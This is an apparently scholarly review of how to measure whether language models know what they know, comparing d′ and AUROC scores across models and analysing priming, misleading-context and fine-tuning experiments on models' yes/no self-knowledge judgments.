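Park and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model from Google, show why simple agreement is a poor score. The model answered 92.68% of the questions correctly and said "yes" to 96.34%. Of those "yes" replies, 6.72% were on questions it got wrong. In a round 10,000 questions, that means:

- The model says "yes" 9,634 times, of which 647 are on questions it gets wrong and 8,987 on questions it gets right.
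- It gets 9,268 questions right, so its hit rate is 8,987 / 9,268, or about 0.97.
- It gets 732 questions wrong, so its false-alarm rate is 647 / 732, or about 0.88.
- The z-scores are about 1.88 and 1.20, so d′ is about 0.68.

Gemini 3 Flash's judgment of whether it knows the answer matches the outcome in 90.71% of cases, a measure Park and colleagues call "raw alignment". Answering "yes" every time would have scored higher, at 92.68%. In 88% of the cases where the model was wrong, it had said that it knew the answer.

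The table covers all eight untrained models from Park and colleagues' main comparison. The hit and false-alarm rates are calculated from their figures in the same way, and the "constant reply" column gives the agreement a model would reach by always saying "yes" or always saying "no", whichever is higher.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Raw agreement | Constant reply | d′ |
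|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 95% | 77% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 97% | 88% | 90.7% | 92.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 84% | 53% | 81.9% | 93.2% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 36.2% | 48% | 24% | 61.7% | 50.4% | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 18.2% | 23% | 15% | 62.7% | 64.3% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 53.8% | 58% | 50% | 53.3% | 57.1% | 0.20 |
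| Llama3.2 3B | 53.7% | 14.6% | 17% | 12% | 49.6% | 53.7% | 0.20 |
| Gemma3 4B | 46.5% | 19.1% | 20% | 19% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 0.04 |

Only Qwen2.5 7B has higher raw agreement than a constant reply. Of the three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest raw agreement but the highest d′. GPT 5.2 matches its d′ but says "no" much less often. If a program searched the web whenever the model said "no", it would catch 47% of Claude's wrong answers and 23% of GPT's, but it would also search for 16% of the answers Claude already had and 5% of those GPT had.

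Low accuracy can inflate agreement as easily as high accuracy can. Qwen2.5 3B got 1.77% of a set of Korean questions right. It reached 95.11% agreement mostly by replying "no" when asked whether it knew the answer, and its d′ was only 0.26.

When a model answers nearly every question correctly, its d′ depends heavily on the few it gets wrong. In a test of 1,000 questions, Gemini 3 Flash would get about 73 wrong and say "yes" to about 65 of those. If it said "no" to just five more of them, its d′ would rise from about 0.65 to 0.95, level with the other two models. Published d′ values for strong models therefore need a confidence interval or a harder set of questions.

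Type 2 d′ is also hard to compare between models of different accuracy, because it corrects for a general readiness to say "yes" but not for how hard the questions are for each model. Psychologists correct for difficulty by dividing another measure, meta-d′, by performance on the task itself. Park and colleagues rejected meta-d′ because it requires questions with two possible answers, and a trivia question has many possible wrong answers. (The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes Park and colleagues' measure as meta-d′, but it is type 2 d′.) Comparing one model with itself, before and after a change that doesn't affect its accuracy, avoids the problem.

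### Scoring J without a cut-off

*Type 2 AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses J itself instead of the word. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly has a higher J than a randomly chosen question it answered wrongly, and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three correct answers have J values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher J in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding the same amount to every J would not change the AUROC, so it too needs to be reported with the average J.

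d′ and AUROC can rank models differently. Qwen2.5 3B judges what it knows slightly better than Qwen2.5 1.5B by d′ (0.29 against 0.20), but worse by AUROC (0.60 against 0.67). The 1.5B model's AUROC is almost level with the 7B model's 0.68.

AUROC and d′ can conflict because d′ depends on a single cut-off, the point where "no" turns into "yes". If J had a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.67 would correspond to a d′ of about 0.63. The 1.5B model gets only 0.20, so its yes-or-no answers lose much of the information in J. The 3B model has a different fault. Park and colleagues point out that it often gave its highest scores to questions it got wrong. When the two measures conflict, an experimenter should plot the whole ROC curve.

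Results still differ between laboratories when they are scored by AUROC. Fu and colleagues report 0.53 for the 1.5B model and 0.74 for the 3B model, while Park and colleagues report 0.67 and 0.60. The gaps run in opposite directions, so no simple correction would reconcile them. Anyone testing a new manipulation has to measure the baseline again with their own prompts and questions.

### Other wordings and "I don't know"

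An effect that appears with only one wording of a question may be caused by that wording. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to rate their work on 38 tasks from 1 to 10 on several measures, including their confidence, effort and ability. The best single rating for each model separated right from wrong answers better than the confidence rating, by about 7 to 10 AUROC points on average. Ability and confidence ratings worked best on tasks that depend on recall, and effort ratings on tasks that depend on reasoning.

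Most of those ratings came after the model had answered, so the results do not apply directly to judgments made beforehand. They do suggest that "Do you know the answer?", "Can you answer this correctly?" and "How able are you to answer this?" are not interchangeable, so experimenters should choose several wordings in advance and report the result for each.

A bigger change is to drop the judgment question. Park and colleagues added an instruction to the factual question to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They counted "I don't know" as a "no" and any other reply as a "yes".

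The two formats gave different results for the untrained models. In the yes/no format, Qwen2.5 7B responded "no" to 26% of all questions despite being able to answer them. Withholding those answers in the other format would have lowered its accuracy from 50% to about 24%, but its accuracy fell by less than one point, so it must have still answered nearly all of them. The new format looked better with Qwen2.5 14B, whose judgments agreed with its accuracy 85% of the time, compared with 57% in the old format.

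Park and colleagues also counted how often three things matched: whether the direct answer was correct, the yes/no judgment, and whether the model attempted an answer in the "I don't know" format. All three matched on 31% of questions for the 1.5B model, 29% for the 3B and 35% for the 7B, compared with the 25% expected from three fair coin tosses. A "no" from these small models therefore reflects their response to one prompt more than a stable judgment of what they know.

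The "I don't know" format is a useful cross-check on asking a model whether it knows the answer, but a poor replacement for it. The model decides whether to answer while it is producing the answer, so a candidate may already have come to mind, which makes it hard to distinguish the cue-familiarity account from Koriat's. Agreement between the two formats guards against accidents of wording. It may not guard against an illusion of knowing, as Park and colleagues argue it does, because a famous name could make a model both say "yes" and attempt an answer it doesn't know.

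### What a good score leaves open

A rule based only on the name in a question can have a high d′. In the first section's example of 200 questions, answering "yes" for every popular name gives 52 hits out of 57 correct answers (a hit rate of 0.91) and 48 false alarms out of 143 wrong ones (a false-alarm rate of 0.34), so d′ is 1.78.

That is nearly twice the best score in Park and colleagues' table. The example overstates the rule's performance because it leaves out subjects of middling popularity, and the rule would score lower on a real test set. But a d′ of 0.95 is well within the range that familiarity alone might produce. AUROC has the same problem, since the rule scores 0.79 on it.

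Fame is only one possible shortcut, and Park and colleagues note that a model might also judge by topic if it learns that it does better on questions about actors than on questions about historical events. They use a test on invented facts to try to rule out familiarity, but the scores in their main table come from ordinary trivia questions and cannot rule it out.

An experimenter can make the scores more informative by computing them separately within groups of equally familiar questions. A model that answers "yes" whenever a name is popular gives the same reply to every question in a group, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are equal and it shows no discrimination. Any discrimination within the groups must come from something else, which might be access to the answer, the topic, or a kind of familiarity that the experimenter did not measure, such as how often the name appears with the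 particular detail in the question.

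## Adding familiar words to the prompt without giving the answer

A more direct test than grouping questions by familiarity is to make a question more familiar and see whether the model becomes more likely to say it can answer. Psychologists have tested people this way by showing them some of a question's words before asking it.

In people, the priming words leave a trace in memory that lasts from one task to the next. A model's weights stay the same between prompts, so the priming words have to go in the same prompt as the question. The model can then use them as information, which causes most of the difficulties with this experiment.

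### Building the prompts

An experiment that primes the question "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" with five words needs at least three versions of the prompt.

| Condition | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| No context | None |
| Related words | novel, Regency, marriage, sisters, estate |
| Unrelated words | planet, rings, telescope, orbit, probe |

The unrelated words control for the effect of putting any five words before the question. They should match the related words in number and in tokens, because a rare word can take up several tokens. A simple way to match them is to swap lists between questions. For a question about Saturn, the words about planets are the related list and the words about Regency England are the unrelated list. For a question about Regency England, the lists switch roles. Each list then appears in both conditions, so a difference between the conditions can't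 come from one set of words being longer or stranger.

The baseline without context is necessary because a gap between related and unrelated words could mean that the related words raised J or that the unrelated words lowered it. *Nudgeability* (2026) shows that even a neutral sentence can change a model's behaviour. It tested the effect of adding sentences to prompts for models that could either answer a problem or hand it to a tool. Neutral sentences usually had little effect, with a median shift of 0.9 percentage points, but one model's behaviour shifted by 31.4 points on one set of questions.

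Real words have meanings that could suggest an answer, so an experimenter may also want a control made of nonsense words, which are unlikely to do so. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) generates nonsense text by drawing made-up words at random from a fixed list and joining them with spaces.

The same words have to come first in both the judgment run and the answer run. If they appeared only before the judgment, the judgment and the accuracy score would come from different conditions.

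### Keeping the answer out

A list of related words can easily contain the answer, or part of it. TriviaQA comes with a list of accepted forms for each answer, so a program can search the context for all of them. The search should ignore capitalization and punctuation, and should match whole words, so that a longer word containing "Austen" doesn't count.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, describes a careful version of this for whole passages, meant to turn a passage that supported the right answer into one that supported a wrong answer. Setiawan replaced every mention of the answer, including its other accepted forms, with a name of the same type, then searched the passage again to check that the answer was gone. Setiawan dropped questions that had no clean replacement, which left 532 of 1,000. For those 532, the search found no remaining exact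 match for the main form of the answer.

The same paper describes a way to choose related text that lacks the answer. A search system ranks Wikipedia passages by how well they match the question, and the experimenter takes the highest-ranked ones that contain no form of the answer.

Searching the added words for the answer does not catch clues to it. For the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", the words "Manchester, Britpop, brothers, guitar" contain no form of "Oasis" but almost reveal it. The only general way to guard against such clues is to measure accuracy again with the words added. If related words raise the judgment J from 0.60 to 0.70 and accuracy from 40% to 50%, a model that based its judgment only on its stored answers would have shown the same change, so we learn nothing about familiarity from the experiment.

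Average accuracy isn't enough for this check, because a prime can help on some questions and hurt on others. In *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), irrelevant text lowered a Llama-3 model's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%. Yet the model's three most likely answers all came from the question, rather than the added text, on slightly fewer than half of the questions.

If a model gets a question right half the time and answers it 32 times per condition, a prime that does nothing will still appear to change accuracy on that question by about 10 percentage points on average. The experimenter can run the baseline twice to measure how much difference chance produces, and count only what exceeds it. For the same reason, the experimenter should select questions using one set of answers and report accuracy from a fresh set.

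There also has to be some evidence that the prime made the question more familiar. One candidate is *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

*FAMICOM* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses perplexity to estimate how familiar a whole prompt is to a model. A priming experiment needs the perplexity of only the question's words, given the text before them. If the model gives every token of the question a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. If related words before the question raise those probabilities to 0.5, it falls to 2. If the perplexity is the same after related and unrelated words, the prime probably failed, and an unchanged J is not evidence that familiarity has no effect on J.

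Li and colleagues also measured familiarity as the average similarity between a prompt's most surprising words. Across 28 multiple-choice tasks, this measure's correlation with accuracy was only 0.43. A prompt's familiarity is therefore at best loosely related to how well a model will do on it, and measuring one doesn't replace measuring the other.

### Repeating the question's own words

Lists of related words add material that the question doesn't contain, which is an important difference from the human experiments. Reder, and Schwartz and Metcalfe, primed people with words that later appeared in the questions or as cues.

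A closer copy for models would put words from the question into an unrelated task earlier in the prompt. The experimenter might present a list such as "lantern, *Pride and Prejudice*, bicycle, orchard", with a pleasantness rating from 1 to 5 beside each item, and then ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The control list would contain the title of a different book. The experimenter should write the ratings in advance, because a model that produced its own might add a comment about Regency novels, and its ratings would differ from one run to the next.

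An advantage of this design is that the prime contains only what the model will read in the question anyway. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) offers an explanation of the human result that fits this design well. In that theory, memories have keys, which are compared with a cue, and values, which hold the content. Making a cue more familiar may strengthen its match to the keys without making the right key more likely to match. That would strengthen the feeling of knowing without improving recall.

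The direct-access account predicts no change in J when the title appears twice, and the cue-familiarity account predicts a rise. Koriat's account predicts a rise only if the repetition leads the model to retrieve more answers, which the experimenter can check by looking at the answers. The experiment would be more convincing if it varied the number of earlier mentions, say one, two, four and eight. If J rose steadily while accuracy stayed flat, the result would be hard to attribute to a quirk of one prompt.

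This method also has weaknesses. One more mention probably adds little familiarity to a title as famous as *Pride and Prejudice*, so moderately famous names would work better. People may not connect the word-rating task with the later question, but the model has both in its prompt. It could treat the repeated title as a sign that the prompt is about that book and that an answer is expected.

### Six contexts for 1,460 questions

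Fu and colleagues ran the model experiment closest to this procedure, but they used lists of words and full sentences instead of repeating the question's own terms. They tested Qwen2.5 7B with a "judgment channel", a small set of added weights trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They put short contexts before TriviaQA questions and removed contexts that contained the correct answer, which left 1,460 of 5,000 questions.

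| Context before the question | J | Change in J | Accuracy | Change in accuracy | J minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | | 0.408 | | 0.191 |
| Related words | 0.674 | +0.075 | 0.478 | +0.070 | 0.196 |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | −0.415 | 0.424 | +0.016 | −0.240 |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | +0.078 | 0.510 | +0.102 | 0.167 |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | +0.173 | 0.397 | −0.011 | 0.375 |
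| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | −0.301 | 0.436 | +0.028 | −0.138 |

The last column is calculated from the others. The comparison is fair because training pushed J towards the model's actual chance of being right.

Adding related words is the closest manipulation here to cue priming, but it fails the accuracy check because the model got about 102 more questions right with the words than without them. J rose by almost exactly as much as accuracy, exceeding it by 0.19 without the words and 0.20 with them. The words seem to have helped the model find answers, and its judgment rose accordingly, as expected if that judgment depends on direct access to the answer.

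Fu and colleagues emphasise the comparison between related and unrelated words, where J differs by 0.490, far too much to be chance. But about 85% of that difference (0.415) comes from unrelated words lowering J relative to no context. Without the no-context row, the result would look like a very strong priming effect. The puzzle is why five or ten unrelated words make a model deny knowing things that it then answers correctly as often as before.

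None of the three accounts in its simple form predicts that drop, because the question still contains the same familiar names and accuracy rose slightly, by about 23 questions, which could be noise. Cue familiarity could still explain the drop if out-of-place text makes the question after it less familiar to the model, much as made-up words felt new to people in certain contexts. Measuring the question's perplexity after unrelated words would test this. The other studies below make more ordinary explanations more likely.

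Incorrect related sentences were the only condition that raised J without raising accuracy. They raised J by 0.173, more than twice as much as related words did, while the model got about 16 fewer questions right. This shouldn't happen if the judgment depended only on access to the correct answer.

It is harder to say whether the sentences worked through familiarity. Correct and incorrect sentences are both about the question's subject, so they should make the question about equally familiar, yet the incorrect ones raised J by 0.095 more. Koriat's account offers a natural explanation, because in Koriat's account, wrong candidate answers count as well as right ones. The filter removed contexts that contained the correct answer but not those that contained a wrong one, so a false sentence could give the model a complete candidate answer ("the novel was written by Charlotte Brontë") while a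 true one could not.

A result in Liu, Jain and colleagues' *LLM Microscope* (2025) counts against this reading. The researchers used a language model to replace the right answers in TriviaQA's source documents with wrong ones. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 33.2% when it was given those documents. In the other experiment, the incorrect sentences lowered the accuracy of the same model, with its added training, by about one point. Perhaps those sentences seldom contained a usable wrong answer, or perhaps the model adopted wrong answers mainly on the 59% of questions it was getting wrong anyway, where doing so doesn't lower accuracy. Counting how often the model's answer repeats something from the sentence would easily distinguish these possibilities.

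Fu and colleagues also didn't test the same contexts on the model before its judgment training, so, as they acknowledge, they can't tell whether the training created this sensitivity to context or the model already had it. The training prompt contained only the question and a fixed request for a judgment, so any text in front of it was unusual for the trained channel. The results for each context are averages, so they don't show whether J became worse at separating questions the model got right from those it got wrong, or only shifted up or down as a whole.

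### Source material and hints in 2022

Some of the same patterns had appeared four years earlier in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models developed at Anthropic to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and marked each one right or wrong, and the model learned to predict the marks from the question alone.

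"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tests how text in the prompt affects P(IK), the probability a model assigns to knowing the answer. In one example, a model with 52 billion parameters gave a P(IK) of 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" Putting a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised P(IK) to 78%. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find in them.

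An article that contains the answer makes the subject more familiar and the answer more accessible, so this test can't separate the two effects. It does show that a judgment learned from questions alone responds to other text in the prompt, which must be true for priming with familiar words to work.

The tests with hints are more informative. Kadavath and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems that they had not trained P(IK) on. Good hints were worked solutions, shown to the model in different fractions. Bad hints were solutions that the model had written and that ended in a wrong answer. Distracting hints were solutions to different problems.

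P(IK) generally rose as the model saw more of a good hint. Bad hints also raised it, but less, and distracting hints lowered it. Likewise, in the TriviaQA experiment, wrong but relevant material raised J and unrelated material lowered it.

The agreement strengthens the finding somewhat, since one experiment used trivia and the other mathematics, with different models. But the hint results include only P(IK), not how often the model solved the problems when given each hint. A bad hint can contain correct steps before its first error, and if those steps helped the model, a somewhat higher P(IK) would be justified. Both groups also trained their models to make the judgments, so the older study can't serve as the missing untrained control.

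### Why unrelated text lowers the judgment

Irrelevant text has also lowered stated confidence in models with no special training in judging what they know. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, a question together with evidence written for a different question. The models stated their confidence along with an answer rather than beforehand, but the comparison is still useful because accuracy is available for every condition.

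| Model and questions | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science questions | −0.137 | −0.140 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | −0.137 | −0.148 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | +0.025 | −0.012 |
| GPT-4o, science questions | −0.064 | −0.030 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | −0.037 | −0.005 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | −0.034 | −0.045 |

Confidence fell in five of the six comparisons. For GPT-3.5 on the first two sets, though, the added text distracted the model and accuracy fell by about as much as confidence, so the lower confidence was justified. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of distraction in all six models they tested. Putting an unrelated document before the question lowered their accuracy on TriviaQA by 2 to 15 points. The added text hardly distracted GPT-4o on TriviaQA, and hardly lowered its confidence.

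Nothing in this table resembles a fall of 0.415 with no loss of accuracy. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) propose the rule that if a model gives the same answer with and without an unrelated text, its uncertainty should stay about the same. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents from a search to answer from.) They wrote the rule for uncertainty about an answer already given, but it also works for judgments made before answering. An experimenter can apply it to only the questions where the model's answer didn't change. If J still falls sharply on those, the unrelated words have affected the judgment in some way other than by changing the answer.

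Unrelated words might lower J by making the model lean towards "no". In *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), adding irrelevant text to questions about a picture made models that take both images and text say "yes" less often in most settings, whatever they knew. If the same happens in Qwen2.5 7B, J would fall for reasons that have nothing to do with self-knowledge. A good check is to put the same words in front of plain yes/no questions such as "Is Paris in France?" Another is to ask the reverse question, "Would you get this question wrong?" A model that simply leans towards "no" will say it more often to both versions, while a model that has become less sure of itself will say "no" more often to the original and "yes" more often to the reversed one.

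The model may also treat the added words as evidence. "Can you answer this question correctly?" after a list of planets could mean "from what you know" or "from the text above", and a model that interprets it the second way will reasonably answer "no". The experiments with images and text suggest this happens, because irrelevant text usually had a larger effect when the prompt presented it as possibly related to the picture.

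Setiawan's experiment shows how strong this reading can become when the prompt encourages it. The prompt told three small models to use only the passages provided and, in one version, to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the time, and what they remembered about the question made almost no difference to whether they tried. The instruction explains much of this, since *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when the text lacked what they needed. In a priming experiment, the prompt should therefore state that the words are unrelated to the question and that the judgment is about the model's own knowledge. Running the experiment with and without that statement would show how much of the fall in J it removes.

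Extra text can sometimes raise a model's confidence instead of lowering it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in partly finished solutions, and they rated the same piece of reasoning higher, on average, when it came with additional context. Rating visible work is a different task from judging a bare question, but an experimenter still can't assume which way an irrelevant text will move the judgment.

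### When the added text is wrong

Adding wrong but relevant material to the prompt is the most promising way to separate judgment from accuracy, but its results are also the hardest to interpret. In Setiawan's experiment, the models abstained almost every time when the answer was missing. When one passage supported a false answer, the same models, under the same explicit instruction to abstain, answered 41.6% of the questions. They repeated the planted name in 63% of those cases and gave the right answer in only 3%. The result is little evidence about the models' knowledge of themselves, because the text made an answer seem available and they had been told to trust it. A priming study should use the same method of counting repeated names.

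In a test reported in *The Civilization Framework* (2026), agents with limited means of checking claims received a wrong answer from outside before they gave their own. Their stated confidence rose from 45.5 to 69.2 out of 100, while their accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.0%. The experimenters classed the confidence results as exploratory and did not correct them for multiple comparisons. This resembles the result with incorrect related sentences, but it concerns confidence in an answer rather than a judgment made before answering.

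The results were less consistent when Kim and colleagues replaced the true evidence with statements that contradicted it. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 70.2% and its confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.80. On GSM8K, where it got only 7.8% right without help, its accuracy fell to 2.3% but its confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93. False statements may raise a model's confidence when it knows little that contradicts them, but cause a conflict when it already has an answer. However, GPT-4o's confidence on GSM8K fell from 0.92 to 0.88 even though it too got most of the problems wrong, so the evidence for this explanation is thin.

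If this is right, a priming experiment should report questions the model usually gets right separately from those it never gets right. On the questions it never gets right, accuracy can't fall, and a false candidate answer has nothing to compete with. Any rise in J on these questions could come from the candidate, so they should also be used to test familiarity alone, by priming with the question's own words, which supply no candidate.

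### Failures and how to spot them

| Failure | How it shows in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The context contains the answer or a strong clue | Accuracy rises with related words, most of all on questions the model never got right without them | Search for every accepted form of the answer, then drop the questions where accuracy still rises |
| The context distracts the model | Accuracy falls with unrelated words, or the average holds steady while more answers change than between two baseline runs | Shorten the context, and compare changes question by question |
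| The model reads the context as evidence | J falls after unrelated words with no loss of accuracy, and recovers when the prompt states that the words don't matter | State that the judgment is about the model's own knowledge |
| The context makes the model lean towards "no" | "Yes" becomes rarer on plain factual yes/no questions too, and "no" becomes commoner on the reversed judgment question | Report J relative to the control questions |
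| The context supplies a wrong candidate | J rises, accuracy doesn't, and wrong answers repeat a name from the context or settle on a single name | Use the question's own words as the prime |
| The prime doesn't make the question more familiar | The question's perplexity is the same after related and unrelated words | Choose less famous names or repeat them more often |

A prime can give clues on some questions and distract the model on others, and the two effects can cancel out. If clues help on 50 questions and distraction hurts equally on 50 others, average accuracy stays the same and the prime appears clean. J might still rise on the questions with clues and not change on the rest, which would raise average J at constant average accuracy, as cue familiarity predicts. Detecting this requires comparing J and accuracy on each question, with enough sampled answers to distinguish a real change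 from chance.

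## Making the answer easier to reach while the question stays the same

Priming changes the cue and can easily change access to the answer too. The opposite experiment keeps the question's wording the same and makes the answer easier to produce, as Schwartz and Metcalfe did when they had people generate target words instead of reading them. With a language model, an experimenter can change the weights to teach it answers it lacked, or supply the start of an answer and let the model finish it.

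The direct-access account predicts that J rises on questions the model has become able to answer. The cue-familiarity account predicts no change, because the names in the question are as familiar as before. Koriat's account makes a less definite prediction, because a model that used to answer "Charlotte Brontë" and now answers "Jane Austen" retrieved one name both times, so learning the right answer need not raise J.

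### Fine-tuning on the answers

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on factual questions and their answers, and measured the models' accuracy and judgments before and after. The "yes" column in this table follows from the models' accuracy and error rates.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" overall | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
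|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 25% → 1% | 15% → 2% | 28% → 1% | 0.519 → 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 58% → 63% | 62% → 64% | 56% → 62% | 0.529 → 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 17% → 16% | 32% → 14% | 8% → 18% | 0.739 → 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 66% → 51% | 80% → 61% | 51% → 36% | 0.724 → 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 70% → 78% | 81% → 85% | 50% → 59% | 0.762 → 0.766 |
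| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 82% → 87% | 92% → 92% | 62% → 73% | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 83% → 74% | 84% → 75% | 81% → 70% | 0.672 → 0.634 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, and AUROC fell in six. Four of the seven said "yes" less often as they learned more, although "yes" replies should have become more common if the models based their judgments on stored answers. Qwen2.5 3B gained 12 points of accuracy but then said "yes" slightly more often to questions it got wrong than to questions it got right. The 14B and 32B models said "yes" more often, by about as much as their accuracy rose, but the 32B model's hit rate stayed at 92% while its false-alarm rate rose by 11 points.

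"Six of seven" overstates the result. The two smallest models were near chance before the update, so their discrimination had little room to fall. Three others fell by only 0.026 to 0.042, each in a single training run. The 3B model's fall of 0.220 is too large to dismiss, and a similar fall occurred in a separate set-up with exact-match marking (0.724 to 0.519). In that set-up the 7B model's score also had a large fall, from 0.735 to 0.592, while the 14B model's again rose slightly.

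AUROC can also fall when no judgment changes. Suppose a model has J values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 on four questions and gets only the first two right. Both right answers have higher J values than both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. If the model then learns the answer to the last question and J stays at 0.2, the three right answers have J values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and the wrong one has 0.3. The AUROC is now 2/3. The cue-familiarity account predicts this pattern after an update because J depends on the names in the question, which stay the same while the set of correct answers changes.

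### Did the update damage the yes/no reply?

The rival explanation is that fine-tuning disrupts how a model replies to "Can you answer this question correctly?", regardless of what the model knows. Disrupting J in this way would also lower AUROC, but the drop would not be evidence about where judgments come from.

Several of Fu and colleagues' results support this reading. The 0.5B model almost stopped saying "yes", while in another experiment the 7B model said it to nearly everything after five passes through the training questions. The 7B model's accuracy on the taught questions rose from 0.680 to 0.874, but its AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458. On questions outside the training set, its accuracy fell from 0.672 to 0.546, so it had lost knowledge as well as gained it. AUROC there fell to 0.519, but it averaged 0.627 in three repeat runs with a larger training batch, which is unrelated to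 which facts the model was learning. On a separate split, ordinary fine-tuning also cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.798 to 0.368, and training that does that much damage could plausibly spoil the model's judgments too.

They also designed a gentler update, which makes a better test. They sampled 32 of the model's own replies to each question, replaced only the wrong answers in them, and trained only on the answer tokens. They then measured the 7B model on the 5,000 training questions and 1,000 others. The "yes" rates can again be calculated from the published error rates.

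| | Accuracy | "Yes" overall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 taught questions | 68% → 97% | 81% → 68% | 0.702 → 0.575 |
| 1,000 untaught questions | 67% → 68% | 81% → 68% | 0.688 → 0.603 |

The untaught questions serve as a control, because any general effect of training on the reply should appear in both rows. "Yes" became rarer by 13 or 14 points in both. The model gained about 1,400 answers in the first row and almost none in the second, yet it claimed to know no more of the taught questions than of the untaught ones. This is stronger evidence against direct access than the drop in AUROC, because general damage can explain why "yes" became rarer but less easily explains why the new answers made no further difference.

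The comparison counts "yes" replies, but average J in each row would be a more sensitive measure. The AUROC of 0.603 on the untaught questions means that the reply already carried less information than before, and a badly weakened signal might miss new answers that a stronger one would register. The result also supports cue familiarity less than it might seem to. The model read each taught question 32 times during training, and if that made the questions more familiar, J should have risen relative to the untaught ones. But training adjusted the weights only to make the answers more probable, so the questions' words may not have become more familiar. Comparing the questions' perplexity before and after training would settle this.

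Fu and colleagues could repair the judgments by training the seven models on the yes/no judgment after the update, which raised AUROC above its starting value in every model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such training could teach a model to judge by the kind of question, the shortcut that Park and colleagues describe.

Judgment training also goes out of date. One trained judgment channel was frozen after the first of three successive updates and then repeatedly tested on the same 1,000 questions. Its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.798 to 0.754, but its false-alarm rate rose from 46% to 75%, although accuracy on those questions stayed between 64% and 66%. Updates seem to change the level of J much more than how it ranks questions.

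### Editing 200 facts

Fine-tuning can affect everything a model does. MEMIT, which writes many facts into a model at once, changes selected weights directly without further training, so it should have fewer side effects. Fu and colleagues used it to insert 200 facts, then tested the model on those facts and on 1,000 unrelated trivia questions.

| | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 200 edited facts | 0.035 → 0.640 | 0.594 → 0.553 |
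| 1,000 unrelated questions | 0.633 → 0.627 | 0.726 → 0.709 |

General damage to the model is a poor explanation here, because accuracy and discrimination on other questions hardly changed (bottom row). The 0.041 drop in AUROC on the edited facts is well within the noise. Before the edit, the model got only 7 of the 200 right, so the starting AUROC compares 7 questions with 193 and has a standard error of about 0.11.

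The AUROC after the edit is more useful because the model now got 128 facts right and 72 wrong, which lowers the standard error to about 0.04. At 0.553, it is barely distinguishable from chance. All 200 facts had gone through the same edit, so a judgment based on stored answers should have separated the 128 facts for which the edit worked from the 72 for which it did not, but the model's judgments hardly did. However, the model may never have been good at judging questions of this type, and the 7 it got right before the edit are too few to tell.

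The average J on the 200 facts, before and after the edit, is missing. If J depends on direct access to the answer, it should have risen steeply, because accuracy rose by 60 points.

Anyone repeating either study should randomly split one pool of questions into taught and untaught halves. They should then take the change in J on taught questions that went from always wrong to always right, and subtract the change on untaught questions that stayed wrong. If J rises by 0.10 on these taught questions and 0.08 on the untaught ones, only 0.02 can come from the new answers. Asking plain yes/no questions before and after teaching would again show any general bias towards one reply.

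### Supplying the first token

The other way to make an answer easier to reach doesn't change the model's weights. People with a word on the tip of the tongue often recover it when they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 open models of 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They asked a question, put the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue. If that token was "Jane", the model had to supply "Austen". The main results cover only questions whose answers are at least two tokens long, because otherwise the cue would be the whole answer.

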